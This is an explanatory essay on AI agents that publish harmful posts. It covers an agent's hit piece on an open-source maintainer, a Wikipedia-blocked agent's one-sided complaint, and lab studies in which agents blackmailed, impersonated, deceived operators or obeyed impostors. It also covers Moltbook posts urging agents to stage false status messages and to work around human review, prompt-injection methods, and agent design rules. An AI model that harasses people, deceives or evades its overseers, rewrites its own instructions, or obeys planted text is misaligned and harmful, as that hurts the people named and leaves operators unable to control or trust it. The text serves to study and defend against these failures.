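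The technology site Ars Technica then covered the story and quoted sentences Shambaugh had never written. His blog blocks programs that collect text for AI, so he guessed that someone had asked a chatbot for quotations and that it had made them up when it couldn't open the page. Ars Technica withdrew the article and admitted that the quotations came from an AI tool, and the reporter apologised. The invented sentences were not hostile, and one of them, a warning that inaccurate claims can become part of "a persistent public record", was close to what he believes. But the withdrawal did him some harm too, because some readers took it to mean that the events were in doubt.

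MJ Rathbun had no part in the mistake at Ars Technica, but the mistake shows how a false claim about a private person can spread once a dispute attracts attention, even through people who wish him well. It also shows what happens when an author has a reputation to protect. More than 1,300 readers commented on Ars Technica's statement, and they knew whom to blame, while the people angry at MJ Rathbun had only an account to blame.

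Shambaugh worries most about readers that are AI systems. He wonders whether ChatGPT, if a future employer asked it to look into him, would find the post and report that he is prejudiced. When he asked several chatbots to research the affair, they often stopped partway, which he attributed to their safety filters. Two readers offered a simpler explanation. Visitors had covered the agent's pages with a test phrase that makes Claude models stop responding, so a Claude model that opened those pages would stop whatever was written there about him. His worry therefore remains untested, but it is reasonable, since such a post can stay online for years and an employer's software may weigh it without identifying who wrote it.

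The attack failed to achieve its apparent goal, as the maintainers never accepted the code. Shambaugh thinks he was unusually well prepared. He knew at once that the author was an agent and not an obsessive person who might turn up at his house. He had already removed his personal details from the companies that sell them. He also had the time and skill to spend hours that day on a reply, which soon drew a large audience. A person without these advantages might have found it easier to accept the code.

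### Who wrote it

Much of the argument about the case is about how far the agent acted alone. The operator published the agent's instruction file, which Shambaugh reprints on The Shamblog. The file includes the line "Your a scientific programming God!" and a list of principles, among them "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". A section headed "The Only Real Rule" contains instructions not to be an asshole and not to leak private things, followed by "Everything else is fair game."

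Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was. Getting a model to misbehave usually takes elaborate prompts that trick it, but this file described a blunt, confident character in plain English, without any tricks. One reader, who was promoting his own software, rightly noted that the agent's only safeguards were in that file and that nothing enforced them.

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval. The agent's code request, attack and apology all came during one unbroken run of activity, and it produced its research and long posts faster than a person could have. The posts show signs of AI writing, whereas the operator's statement contains spelling mistakes and a different kind of apostrophe. The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd for someone trying to cause trouble. The agent's actions also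 fit its instruction file.

Within this 75%, the operator may have written a combative file, or the agent may have made it more combative by editing it. "Your a" and "1st ammendment" look like a person's mistakes, but many other lines read as if a model wrote them. The file included an invitation for the agent to edit it, and the operator says they don't know when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" were added. Shambaugh thinks the truth is somewhere between the two explanations.

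Shambaugh thinks there is a 20% chance that the operator ordered the attack or saw it coming and let it happen. The operator is anonymous, so nobody can verify what they say, and they apologised halfheartedly after six days of silence. They could have messaged the agent at any point in the 59 hours. Someone also stood to profit, because a cryptocurrency named after the agent appeared within two hours of the story going viral, though Shambaugh suspects outsiders created it.

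The remaining 5% is for the possibility that a person was pretending to be an agent. Nobody had seen an agent do this before, and Shambaugh cites an early estimate from Tsinghua University that people posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

Most of the evidence for Shambaugh's 75% estimate that the agent acted alone shows that a model wrote the text, which hardly anyone disputes. It is weaker evidence on whether someone told the model to write it. An operator who typed "write a post about this guy" would have left the same writing style, speed and regular activity. To tell whether the agent acted alone or followed an order, Shambaugh has mainly the operator's word, the apology and the lack of other attacks. His 5% estimate that a person wrote the text is therefore better supported than his split between 75% for an agent acting alone and 20%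 for one following an order.

### The sceptics

Bruce Schneier linked to the story in *Malicious AI* (Schneier on Security, 2026), where a commenter, Daniel Feenberg, objected that nobody can call the agent autonomous without having seen the prompt. He added that a person is to blame either way, because an AI can no more take responsibility than a typewriter can. Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied* found much of the coverage too credulous. The AI Incident Database's *Report 6893* (2026) includes the word "Allegedly" in its title for the case.

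Feenberg is right about the evidence. Apart from the agent's public activity on GitHub, no logs are available, and the operator has deleted the agent's machines, leaving its internal structure "unrecoverable", according to the statement in Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?*. Another commenter on Schneier's blog replied that people who have used OpenClaw agree it could do all this without help, so even if someone steered this agent, the next one may not need steering. That is a good reason to prepare for such cases, but it doesn't show whether anyone steered this agent.

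His point about responsibility is also right about blame, whatever the law turns out to be, but it doesn't settle what to permit. Knowing that someone, somewhere, was responsible for a post that no person had read would not have helped Shambaugh on the day of the attack.

### What each explanation means for permission to publish

Shambaugh says it matters little whether a person ordered the attack or the agent started it, because a person who can order one with almost no effort is just as worrying. That is true for the target, but anyone deciding what an agent may publish needs different safeguards for the two cases.

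If the agent acted alone, the main problem was that the operator had given it standing permission to blog and habitually answered its reports of comments with "you respond, dont ask me". If posts had required approval, the operator would have seen the one naming Shambaugh before it was published. They might have approved it anyway, since the complaints had little effect on them. But the operator wanted to read about what the agent was working on, and a narrower permission would have been enough for that. The agent could have written freely about its own code and needed approval only for posts about people.

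If the agent also rewrote its own character, checking the instruction file only at the start is not enough. The operator would have to reread the file regularly or stop the agent from editing it. Better still, the operator could put the limits on publishing in the harness, where a change of character would not affect them.

An approval gate is useless if the operator wanted the attack, because the operator gives the approval. In that case, the harm came from publishing under the agent's name. If the operator had signed the post, readers could have asked what this person had against Shambaugh, and the operator's own reputation would have suffered. A model that refuses to write personal attacks would help, and Shambaugh says ChatGPT and Claude do refuse such requests on their websites. One of his readers doubted that this offers much protection, because anyone who wanted an attack would ask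 for an emotional response to discrimination instead.

A person posing as an agent would ignore any rule about agents. But as it becomes more normal for agents to publish under their own names, the excuse "my agent did it" becomes more believable. The reader who doubted the value of such refusals also thought Shambaugh was too quick to call the question of who did it unimportant, because people can pass off deliberate behaviour as an innocent error. If websites could trace each agent's account to a person, that excuse would be less useful, and an operator who ordered an attack would be easier to find.

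By Shambaugh's estimate, a gate could have worked in three cases out of four. That is a strong argument for having one, even if the true figure is closer to half.

### The agent that Wikipedia blocked

A few weeks later, another OpenClaw agent published its side of a dispute. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* follows the dispute from early March 2026, when an account of that name was writing Wikipedia articles about AI safety and forecasting. Volunteers who check new articles recognised the style as AI-written and flagged it on 6 March. The agent then admitted it was an AI and added a notice to its user page. One editor posted a phrase that stops Claude models, which silenced the agent for several days, and another blocked the account for running a bot without approval.

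When the blocking editor later asked about its purpose, the agent answered at length and volunteered what it said was its operator's full name. An editor tried the stopping phrase again, but this time it failed. An editor who searched the agent's code history found signs that the operator had changed the code between the two attempts. The agent then wrote a formal complaint about an editor's conduct. It cited Wikipedia's rules on civility and harassment, objected to the word "clanker" (an insult for robots), and called the stopping phrase an interference with its right to take part. Because the block kept it from filing the complaint in the proper place, it asked uninvolved editors to file it.

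The editors then closed the agent's last way to communicate on the site, and it moved to its own blog. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes the blog: "The talk page is silent now. I can't reply." The agent conceded that the block was fair, but it described the editors who had questioned it as hostile and left out the complaint it had made against one of them. It also wrote about the episode on Moltbook.

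As in Shambaugh's case, a volunteer enforced a rule, and an agent that was trying to keep contributing published an account that left out inconvenient facts. This case was milder, since the agent admitted its own fault and does not seem to have dug into anyone's private life. It was probably also less spontaneous. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026) reports that the operator, Bryan Jacobs, told 404 Media he "might have suggested" that the agent write about its experience. The person in such a post has to live with the result, even if the operator forgets the suggestion within a week. Unlike MJ Rathbun's operator, Jacobs spoke under his own name, so people could question him.

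A formal complaint to an institution deserves more attention than a blog post. It also uses a person's reputation to pressure them, and it can work better than a post because someone has to deal with it. An agent can quote every relevant rule within seconds, and the volunteer it accuses then has to answer each point.

### How common this is

There are few documented cases. On 14 November 2026 the researcher J. Nathan Matias asked online whether anyone was collecting examples of harassment by AI agents, and linked to one example, Shambaugh's. Matias (2026) expects both accidental and deliberate harassment to become more common. Cases can go unnoticed, since someone who gives in to an agent has little reason to say so in public.

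Most refusals seem to end without an attack. MJ Rathbun submitted code to many projects, and Shambaugh knows of no other attack. On 19 March, Wikipedia's editors reported another suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had ignored their warnings. It stopped after they blocked it.

But refusals are becoming more frequent. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026), a study of the AI policies of popular open-source projects, found that 13.8% disallow autonomous agents. The project starship bans OpenClaw by name. dspy's policy includes a line for agents: "If you are an AI agent reading this: do not open PRs" (proposed code changes). A notice like this may prevent some disputes, because no individual has to refuse an agent that obeys it. But matplotlib also had a policy, and MJ Rathbun still blamed the person who applied it.

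Models have done worse in laboratory tests. *Anthropic made LLMs choose between failing and misbehaving and they blackmailed executives* reports that in 2025 researchers put 16 models into simulated companies where blackmailing a colleague would save their mission, and all 16 did it. At the time, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* reported no such behaviour in real use. Scientific American reports that in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a later model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, tried to pressure a maintainer of a real open-source project, someone in Shambaugh's position, into approving malicious code. It also researched the project's maintainers and created fake identities. When challenged, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a different identity.

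Mythos 5 used false names, while MJ Rathbun attacked Shambaugh under its usual name. A rule requiring agents to publish under a single, known name would have banned the fake maintainers but not the attack on Shambaugh.

An agent can spread a serious accusation about a named person without having a grievance or anything to gain. In one experiment with OpenClaw agents, Shapira and colleagues posed as the owner of an agent called Ash, invented an emergency involving one "Haman Harasha", and told Ash to spread the accusation as widely as it could. Because Ash took them for its owner, it emailed its entire mailing list and other people, and tried to post the story on Moltbook. A quick search would have raised doubts, because the name is Hebrew for "Haman the Wicked", the villain of the Book of Esther.

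### What agents write about humans

MJ Rathbun's operator said the agent had spent some time on Moltbook early on, which raises the question of what an agent might pick up there about people who stand in its way. *How Agents Represent Humans* (Xu, Wu and Chang, 2026) studied an April 2026 archive of the site with about 1.08 million posts and 1.11 million comments by 103,408 agents.

They searched the posts for sentences phrased as generalisations about humans, such as "humans are ..." or "why do humans always ...". Removing advertisements and cryptocurrency posts left 17,343 sentences from 14,729 posts. They then used GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, to classify whether each sentence really made a broad claim about humans, what the claim was about and whether it was negative.

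Of these sentences, 5,248 judged humans on competence, autonomy, friendliness or morality, and about 73% of those were negative. Over two thirds of the 5,248 were about competence, and 78% of the competence sentences were negative, typically describing humans as slow, forgetful or unobservant. Another 5,695 sentences described humans in other ways, such as having bodies or cultures, and 85% of these were neutral.

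The researchers also looked for openly hostile posts and found a small number. Some advised agents to manage their operators with staged bugs and false status messages. Others described human review as a weak checkpoint that agents should build around, and one called it a "leash". Such language can spread through comments. Of 36 posts that used insults like "meatbags" and received comments, 11 had comments that repeated the insult, and in 5 of those the commenter had not used such an insult before.

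The 14,729 posts make up 1.4% of all the posts, so agents on Moltbook rarely generalise about humans in this way, at least in the phrasings the researchers searched for. The study did not measure whether agents are kinder about other agents. People also write or direct much of what appears on the site. A remark about humans in general harms no one in particular, so the study does not show how often agents attack individuals.

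An agent that reads Moltbook will sometimes come across the idea that human reviewers are slow, unreliable and in the way. If it can edit its own instruction file, it may copy some of that idea into its character and then see the next reviewer who rejects its work in those terms. Nobody has shown that this happened to MJ Rathbun, the agent in Shambaugh's case. But an operator can easily prevent it by keeping an agent that publishes about real people off such sites, or by locking the file.

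### Criticism of named people

One response would be to forbid agents from criticising people at all. A commenter on Shambaugh's first article took roughly this view, writing that an unsupervised bot should never "make social demands of humans". This rule would be simple and would have protected both Shambaugh and the Wikipedia editors.

It would also stop criticism that people need. An agent that checks published research may find that a scientist's figures are wrong, and readers would want to know. People with authority, even volunteers, sometimes misuse it. If matplotlib's maintainers really had rejected good code out of spite, its users would have wanted to know, and an agent could have reported it as accurately as a person.

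MJ Rathbun's post differed from fair criticism mostly because it claimed things the agent could not have known. The agent could check that Shambaugh had closed the request and had said he did so because the submitter was an agent. It could not check whether he felt insecure, and his personal details were irrelevant to the code. An operator could therefore let an agent report what happened to its own work, but hold back anything about a person's motives, character or private life until someone has read it and is willing to take responsibility for it.

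Such a rule is harder to enforce than it sounds. Software can spot a name in a draft fairly well, but it is much worse at telling a fact from an insinuation. Leaving out the name doesn't help much, because if a post links to the discussion where a reviewer turned the agent down, any reader can identify the reviewer with one click.

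## Why a post is hard to take back

Deleting a post only takes down the original page. The post is irreversible to the extent that its effects outlast the deletion. Other people may have copies of it, including in their inboxes. Other AI systems may have taken in the text, and readers may go on believing it.

### Copies

Search engines and archives copy web pages automatically, and any reader can take a screenshot. Google's Removals and SafeSearch reports tool lets website owners hide a page from Google's results, usually within a day, but it does not affect other search engines. The block lasts about six months, after which the page can reappear unless the owner has deleted it or restricted access to it.

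Someone the agent accuses can't use this tool, because they don't own the agent's website. They can ask Google to update an outdated result, but Google rejects the request if the operator hasn't deleted the text from the page.

The Internet Archive, a non-profit library, keeps old versions of web pages that anyone can look up. According to its *How do I request to remove something from archive.org?*, people can ask it to exclude a site and should state when they controlled that site. Staff review each request but do not guarantee the outcome.

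Copies can survive even when a publisher acts quickly and in good faith. Ars Technica withdrew its article containing invented quotations attributed to Scott Shambaugh, but The Shamblog links to an archived copy, so anyone can still read the quotations. The copy also helped Shambaugh, because it proved what the article had contained. An archive that erased pages on request would make it easier for an operator to hide what an agent had done.

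### Messages that have arrived

An email leaves the sender's control almost at once. Google's *Send or unsend Gmail messages* describes an "Undo" button that works for 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds, depending on the user's settings. Gmail waits that long before it sends the message. The University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send* warns that the sender has no way to recall it after that.

Outlook can recall a delivered message only if the recipient hasn't opened it and both people have work or school accounts in the same organisation, according to Microsoft's *Recall or replace a sent email*. An agent might therefore be able to recall an embarrassing email to its operator's colleague, but not one to someone outside the organisation.

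An agent that sends email through Gmail's web page could click "Undo", but command-line email programs usually have no such option. An agent using one can only send a second email to correct the first, which takes up more of the recipient's time.

### Text that other AI systems have read

Many chatbots answer questions by searching the web and drawing on the pages they find. After the operator deletes a post, these chatbots can no longer open the original, but they can still find copies and articles that quote it. Deletion therefore works fairly well if hardly anyone noticed the post, but badly if it caused a public argument.

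Training on a post is harder to undo. Developers collect large amounts of web text and adjust a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts that text well. Deleting a page doesn't change a model that has already learned from it. A single obscure post probably has little effect, but a model is more likely to reproduce a claim that appeared on many pages. If the developer knows the text is false, it can leave it out of the next model's training data.

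Agents also keep their own notes, so deleting a public page would not have removed the false claim about Heifer International from the notes of the AI Village's agents.

### What readers still believe

Deleting a post only protects people who haven't read it yet. Those who have read it need a correction, and researchers disagree about how well corrections work when the false claim is about a person.

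In *Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates*, Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues (2024) showed Americans mock social media posts about 27 invented politicians. For some politicians, the first post contained an accusation, such as bribery. A second post, apparently from a reputable news source, refuted it and explained how the mistake or lie had come about. For others, neither post contained an accusation.

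Participants rated politicians who had been accused and then cleared lower than politicians nobody had accused. The effect size was d = 0.56 among 437 people and 0.50 in a repeat of the experiment with 517. The d value measures the average gap in ratings relative to how much that gap varied between participants, and 0.5 counts as medium. The effect was about half as large after 20 to 30 minutes and had not shrunk further two days later.

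The refutations repaired most of the damage. Immediately after participants read them, refuted accusations lowered a politician's rating by about a quarter as much as unrefuted ones. Two days later, they lowered it by about two fifths as much, because the effect of the unrefuted accusations had faded faster. By then, participants also remembered the accusations better than the refutations. But poor memory can't fully explain why refuted accusations still had an effect, because the effect remained when Cohen and colleagues counted only the cases in which participants had remembered everything correctly.

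Other experiments are more encouraging. *Did he or didn't he?* (Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues, 2025) reports three, each with about 300 people, who formed an impression of a man called John from 27 short statements. After the researchers retracted a claim that he had kicked his dog in the head, about a fifth of the drop in his likability remained. Claims that he had had an affair or cut down his neighbours' tree had no clear lasting effect once retracted. Each version had only about 100 readers, so the experiments could easily have missed a small effect.

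In an older experiment with 185 people, Greitemeyer and Sagioglou (2015) found that exoneration fully restored an accused researcher's ratings (*Does Exonerating an Accused Researcher Restore the Researcher’s Credibility?*). They described a professor whose university had demanded that he withdraw an article. On a scale from −5 to +5, people who read only the accusation rated him at −0.3. Those who then learned that he was innocent rated him at 1.9, slightly above the 1.6 from people who had never heard of the accusation.

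Part of the difference may come from how much attention readers could give each person. Participants in the two studies with more encouraging results had one man to think about, while Cohen and colleagues asked theirs to keep track of 27 politicians. Reading a social media feed is more like the second task, so the less encouraging result is probably the better guide to what happens online.

The subject of the accusation also matters. *Guilty When Proven Innocent?* (Haesevoets, Reinders Folmer and Brebels, 2024) reports four hiring experiments in which a refuted accusation could still damage an applicant if it concerned their integrity, but not if it concerned their competence. The refutation restored more trust in the integrity cases, but the accusation had destroyed much more. These results suggest that a correction can repair the damage when an agent wrongly calls a reviewer's code slow,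 but that some damage is likely to remain when it calls the reviewer prejudiced, as MJ Rathbun did.

For *Employment Harm from Disclosure of Investigations of Workplace Misconduct and Sexual Harassment*, Hersch and Viscusi (2026) surveyed 3,568 US adults, nearly all employed. Participants rated how strongly they would oppose calling back a qualified job applicant, on a scale from 0 to 100. Among those who compared every type of applicant and gave consistent answers, opposition averaged 4.1 for applicants with no allegations against them and 12.1 for those whom a previous employer had investigated for misconduct and fully cleared. For sexual harassment, the averages were 3.2 and 16.3. Participants with a role in hiring were no more forgiving.

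Opposition was far higher when the investigation ended with "insufficient" evidence, at 40.0 for general misconduct and 49.9 for sexual harassment. An employer's investigation is a stronger warning sign than a post by an unknown agent, so a post would probably do less harm. But nobody formally investigates most online accusations, so the accused can rarely show that anyone has cleared them.

In all these experiments, the researchers made sure participants saw the correction. On the web, many people who read a post never return to the page, so they don't see corrections made there.

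### What each channel allows

The table compares what an operator can undo on common channels after noticing a problem. Noticing it is often the slowest step.

| Channel | What the operator can undo | How quickly | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | Everything | Any time before publication | Nothing in public |
| Scheduled post | Everything | Any time before the release | Nothing in public |
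| Blog page | The page and its Google result | The page at once, the search result usually within a day | Archived copies, screenshots, quotations |
| Social media post | The original post | At once | Screenshots, quotations |
| Public code comment | The text and its earlier versions | At once | A visible record of the change, email notifications |
| Email | Nothing after a short delay | Up to 30 seconds in Gmail | The recipient's copy |
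| Mailing list | Nothing after a short delay, except perhaps the list's web archive | As for email | A copy in every subscriber's inbox |

Comments on code are unusual because people other than the author can remove them. GitHub's *Managing disruptive comments* explains that anyone with permission to change a project can delete comments there, though the deletion leaves a visible entry in the discussion. A maintainer can therefore remove an agent's attack from the project's pages, but not from the agent's blog.

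Editing a comment on GitHub leaves its earlier versions visible to anyone who can read the project, according to GitHub's *Tracking changes in a comment*. The comment's author can delete those versions, but the history still shows who made the edit and when.

### A simple model of the harm

An operator can combine these factors in a rough formula. It is only an illustration, and nobody has measured most of the quantities for real agents:

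expected harm per day = posts per day × share of posts that are harmful × people reached before removal × share of the damage that removal does not repair

Suppose an agent publishes 20 posts a day and 1% of them are harmful, or one harmful post every five days on average. If about 50 people read each post per hour and the operator takes ten hours to notice and delete a harmful one, about 500 people will have read it by then.

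The operator also publishes a correction, which a quarter of those readers see. If two fifths of the damage remains among those who see it, as in the experiment with invented politicians, and all of it among the rest, the unrepaired share is 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.85. The expected harm is then 20 × 0.01 × 500 × 0.85 = 85, equivalent to 85 people a day reading a harmful post and never seeing a correction.

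With these numbers, deleting harmful posts sooner helps more than making sure every reader sees the correction. The result falls to 8.5 if the operator deletes the posts after one hour instead of ten, but only to 40 if the operator still takes ten hours and every reader sees the correction.

The same agent might instead send 20 emails a day, each to one person. The emails can't be taken back, but the result is only 20 × 0.01 × 1 × 1 = 0.2, so an irreversible message can still do less harm than a public post that the operator can delete. However, the formula includes only the number of readers, not who they are. An email that falsely accuses someone to their employer could do more damage than a blog post that 500 strangers read.

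The formula also treats mistakes as independent, but agents can repeat the same mistake, as the Village's agents did with the Heifer claim. On a day when all 20 emails contain the same falsehood, the harmful share is 100% and the result is 20, a hundred times the average. An operator who checks a few messages a week could easily miss such a day.

### Waiting before release

A delay before release helps only if someone checks the post in the meantime, while it is still a draft that nobody outside has seen. Suppose the harness holds each of the 20 posts for two hours. If nobody looks at them, they all appear two hours later and the expected harm is still 85. If someone reads half of them and recognises 80% of the harmful ones among those, 40% of the harmful posts never appear and the expected harm falls to 51.

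Gmail lets users cancel an email for up to 30 seconds after sending it, which helps a person who spots a wrong address just after clicking "Send". This is of little use when an agent sends the email while its operator is asleep. The agent could use the time to check its own message, but it may well overlook the same error.

A fast agent can also write more than a conscientious operator has time to read. An operator who needs three minutes per post and has 15 minutes a day can read five of the agent's 20 daily posts. If the harness releases posts automatically when the delay ends, the other 15 are published unread. A longer delay doesn't help, because the operator still reads only five a day. If the harness holds unread posts indefinitely, 105 are waiting after a week, and the operator will be tempted to approve them all at once.

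An operator can keep up with an agent's posts by limiting the agent to as many as they can read, or by reading only the risky ones. Otherwise, the agent can publish many posts every night before the operator reads them. OpenClaw's half-hourly timer gives an agent 16 chances to publish while its operator sleeps for eight hours. Even an operator who is awake may not step in, as in the case of the agent MJ Rathbun.

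### People regret posts too

People also publish false and cruel things, often in anger and without showing them to anyone first. Hardly anyone thinks people should need permission to post. If an agent makes no more mistakes than a person, it may seem unfair to demand more caution from its operator.

One difference between agents and people is how much they post. By the formula above, an agent whose posts are harmful half as often as a person's, but who posts 20 times as much, does ten times the harm. The Shamblog similarly argues that one person making deliberate attacks could once ruin a few lives at a time but can now reach thousands of people with a hundred agents.

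An agent can publish within minutes, while a person who has to spend an evening researching an opponent may calm down before they finish. But an agent can also correct itself quickly and without embarrassment, as gemini-3-1-pro did when an organiser pointed out its false fundraising record. An operator could have the agent send a correction to everyone who received the original message.

*The Corrections Dilemma* (Freitag, Gochee and colleagues, 2023) tested news retractions with simulated Twitter feeds. The retractions made readers' beliefs more accurate but reduced their trust in the outlet. This gives a news organisation a reason to check a story before publishing it, but also a reason to keep quiet about its mistakes. An agent with no reputation loses nothing when it retracts a post, so it might correct itself more readily than a newspaper. But it also loses nothing by publishing a falsehood,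 and its operator may not lose anything either unless readers can find out who the operator is.

Many websites accept anonymous posters, who also avoid these consequences. An agent that posts once a week is much like an anonymous blogger, and it would be hard to justify much stricter rules for it. The argument for extra caution applies mainly to agents that post around the clock and to operators who run many of them.

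### Posts that need less caution

Many posts are easy to correct. If an agent writes on its own website that a new command is 30% faster when the true figure is 20%, it can fix the error by changing the number and adding a note. The post names nobody, probably has few readers and makes a claim that anyone can test. Most progress reports, instructions and descriptions of the agent's own software are also easy to correct. An operator could reasonably let an agent publish these without prior review and check them once a week.

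Some websites are also built for easy correction. On a wiki, any reader can usually restore the previous version of a page, so a clumsy edit may last only minutes. Undoing the edit still takes a volunteer some time.

Private information needs more caution even when it is true, because there is nothing to correct. If an agent publishes its operator's password, the operator can change it, which makes the copies useless. But copies of a stranger's home address remain useful to anyone who wants to find that person until the stranger moves.

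## How outsiders can make an agent publish

An agent can publish something harmful even if its operator gave it sensible instructions, because it may follow instructions from someone else. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants text where an agent will read it, and the agent treats the text as a command. The outsider doesn't need a password and may have no contact with the operator.

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, says he named prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the website runs them. In both cases, a program mixes its owner's instructions with a stranger's text. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by telling the database which part is the command and which is the stranger's text. A language model has no equally reliable way to separate them, because the harness joins the operator's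 instructions, the agent's notes and the stranger's web page into one long text. Developers train models to give the operator's instructions priority, which makes mistakes rarer but does not eliminate them.

### From planted text to a post

Suppose an agent runs a blog about a piece of software and answers readers' comments. An outsider leaves a comment that looks like an urgent notice from the operator and asks for a public warning about a rival product. The harness adds the comment to the model's prompt. If the model treats the notice as a real instruction, it requests the same tool call as for any other post. The harness carries out the call because the operator has given standing permission to blog, and the web host accepts the agent's usual login. The warning then appears under the agent's name without the outsider having broken into any system.

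If an outsider makes an agent publish something, the operator may not learn of it from the agent. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. Text planted in a marketing email makes the assistant mark a message about an important deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The summary looks ordinary, so the user has no reason to look further. An agent that had published a planted warning could similarly report only that it had answered the comments and updated the blog.

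Outsiders can influence what an agent publishes without prompt injection. If a reader sends the agent a tip and the agent checks it and writes about it, the blog is working as it should. If the tip is false and the agent believes it, the agent has made an editorial mistake that better resistance to injection would not have prevented. Willison also distinguishes injection from jailbreaking, in which users themselves trick a model into producing something its developer forbids. He worries that people who confuse the two will ignore injection because they think the worst outcome is an embarrassing answer.

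### Twenty researchers and six agents

*Agents of Chaos*, the laboratory study of OpenClaw agents, shows many ways outsiders can steer an agent. In February 2026, Shapira and colleagues gave each agent its own virtual machine, an email account and access to Discord, a chat service with shared and private channels. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

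A researcher made one of these attempts, the accusation against the invented "Haman Harasha", shortly after the two weeks ended, using a trick the team had already tested. On Discord, anyone can change their display name, but each account keeps a permanent ID number. When a researcher took the name of Chris, the owner of the agent Ash, in a channel where Ash had already been talking to her, Ash noticed the wrong ID and refused to obey. Ash accepted a researcher who used the same name in a new private channel, where it had no earlier conversation to compare. In the first test, Ash deleted its memory and character files and gave the impostor administrative access.

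In the accusation case, the researcher posing as Chris got Ash to send the emails just by asking. Within minutes, several recipients were asking her about the urgent message. According to the label on the published log, Ash contacted more than 52 agents. Ash also tried to post on Moltbook, and failed only because the site had suspended its account for an unrelated reason. The researcher gave Ash the order directly, so this was impersonation rather than prompt injection in the strict sense, and a model that ignored every instruction hidden in a web page could still have obeyed her.

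Another researcher used a document to control Ash. He persuaded it to write a "constitution" with him for running the Discord server, and Ash saved a link to the document in its memory. The researcher later edited the document to add "holidays" on which Ash was to behave in particular ways. On one of them, Ash tried to get other agents to shut down and sent manipulative emails to an agent called Flux. When the researcher told Ash to follow the document, it refused about half the time, but he reworded the instructions after each refusal until it complied. Ash also shared the link with another agent without being asked, which gave the researcher a way to influence that agent too.

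The agents resisted some attacks that looked more sophisticated. A researcher asked one agent to post a fake system update on Moltbook containing encoded instructions for any agent that read it. The agent decoded the text, recognised the attack and refused. It also refused when the researcher put similar instructions in an image or disguised them as configuration commands. The strange formatting seems to have helped the agent recognise these attacks. The request from the person impersonating Chris, however, looked like an ordinary message from a worried owner.

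These cases show what can happen but not how often, because the team set out to find failures and did not record every unsuccessful attempt. It also gave the agents unrestricted use of the command line and let many people instruct them, against OpenClaw's security advice. But people do run agents this way. IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator, warns that OpenClaw may accept instructions from anyone in a shared channel once an operator connects it. Better models will not fully solve this, because a display name alone does not establish who is typing, so the harness has to check the account ID.

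### Two rules for designing agents

Willison advises against giving an agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world all at once, a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta". An attacker puts an instruction in the untrusted content, and the agent follows it by collecting private data and sending it to the attacker. The theft fails if the agent lacks any of the three.

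An attacker can receive private data through a public blog as easily as by email, because anyone can read the blog. A harmless-looking update on the week's work might mention a customer's name or the dates of the operator's holiday. A link can also carry data in its address, which few readers look at. Willison describes a similar flaw in GitHub's official connector for agents. An attacker could plant text in a public bug report, and an agent that read it could copy material from private projects into a proposed code change. The change would have looked normal to everyone else.

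Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's idea. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse injections, the company advises that an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three properties, a person or another reliable check has to approve what the agent does. Property C is broader than Willison's outgoing channel because it includes actions that leak no data, such as deleting a file.

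### An inbox and a blog

An agent that reads its operator's inbox and runs a public blog under its own name has the lethal trifecta and all three of Meta's properties, because anyone can email it, the inbox is full of private information and the blog is public. An email containing injected instructions could make it publish the operator's correspondence. Neither rule would let the agent run unsupervised, and there are three ways to change the agent.

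The operator could let the agent read email only from trusted senders. This removes property A, but it also prevents the agent from answering new readers. It works only if the harness checks where each message came from, since a display name is as easy to fake in an email as on Discord. A trusted sender may also forward a stranger's text without noticing what is in it.

The operator could instead let the agent read everything but only write drafts, which a person must approve before publication. This restricts property C and keeps the agent useful, as long as the person reads the drafts carefully.

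The last option is to give the agent a separate inbox for readers' letters and no access to the operator's email. This seems to remove property B, so the agent could publish on its own. It could no longer leak the operator's correspondence, but a stranger's letter could still make it accuse someone of fraud. Because the accusation contains no private data, the agent would seriously harm the person it names without breaking either rule.

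The rules were not designed to prevent this. Meta's diagram, as Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes it, labels any pair of the properties "Safe", but Meta warns that its rule does not deal with spam or agents' own mistakes. Meta also counts misinformation in an agent's answer among the less serious results of an injection. That may be reasonable for a private assistant whose user can check the answer, but it is less so for a public blog, where false information reaches people who cannot ask the agent where it came from.

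A strict reading of Meta's rule might still cover this problem. In one of Meta's examples, a research assistant browses the web without access to private data, using a browser with no saved logins. But an agent that runs a blog has to be logged in to it. If a blog account with many followers counts as a sensitive system, the agent has all three properties even with an empty inbox, and a person should approve its posts. This reading suits publishing better, but it would also require approval for harmless progress notes whenever the agent had read something from a stranger.

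An agent's saved notes create another gap in Meta's rule, which applies to one session at a time. On Monday, an agent could read a stranger's letter with its blog tool off and save a summary. On Tuesday, it could read the summary in a new session with the blog tool on. Each session would follow the rule, but the stranger's instruction could still reach the blog. IMDA warns that instructions planted in an agent's memory can survive restarts. An attacker can also split an instruction into parts that look harmless separately, and the agent may combine them weeks later.

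### How often injections succeed

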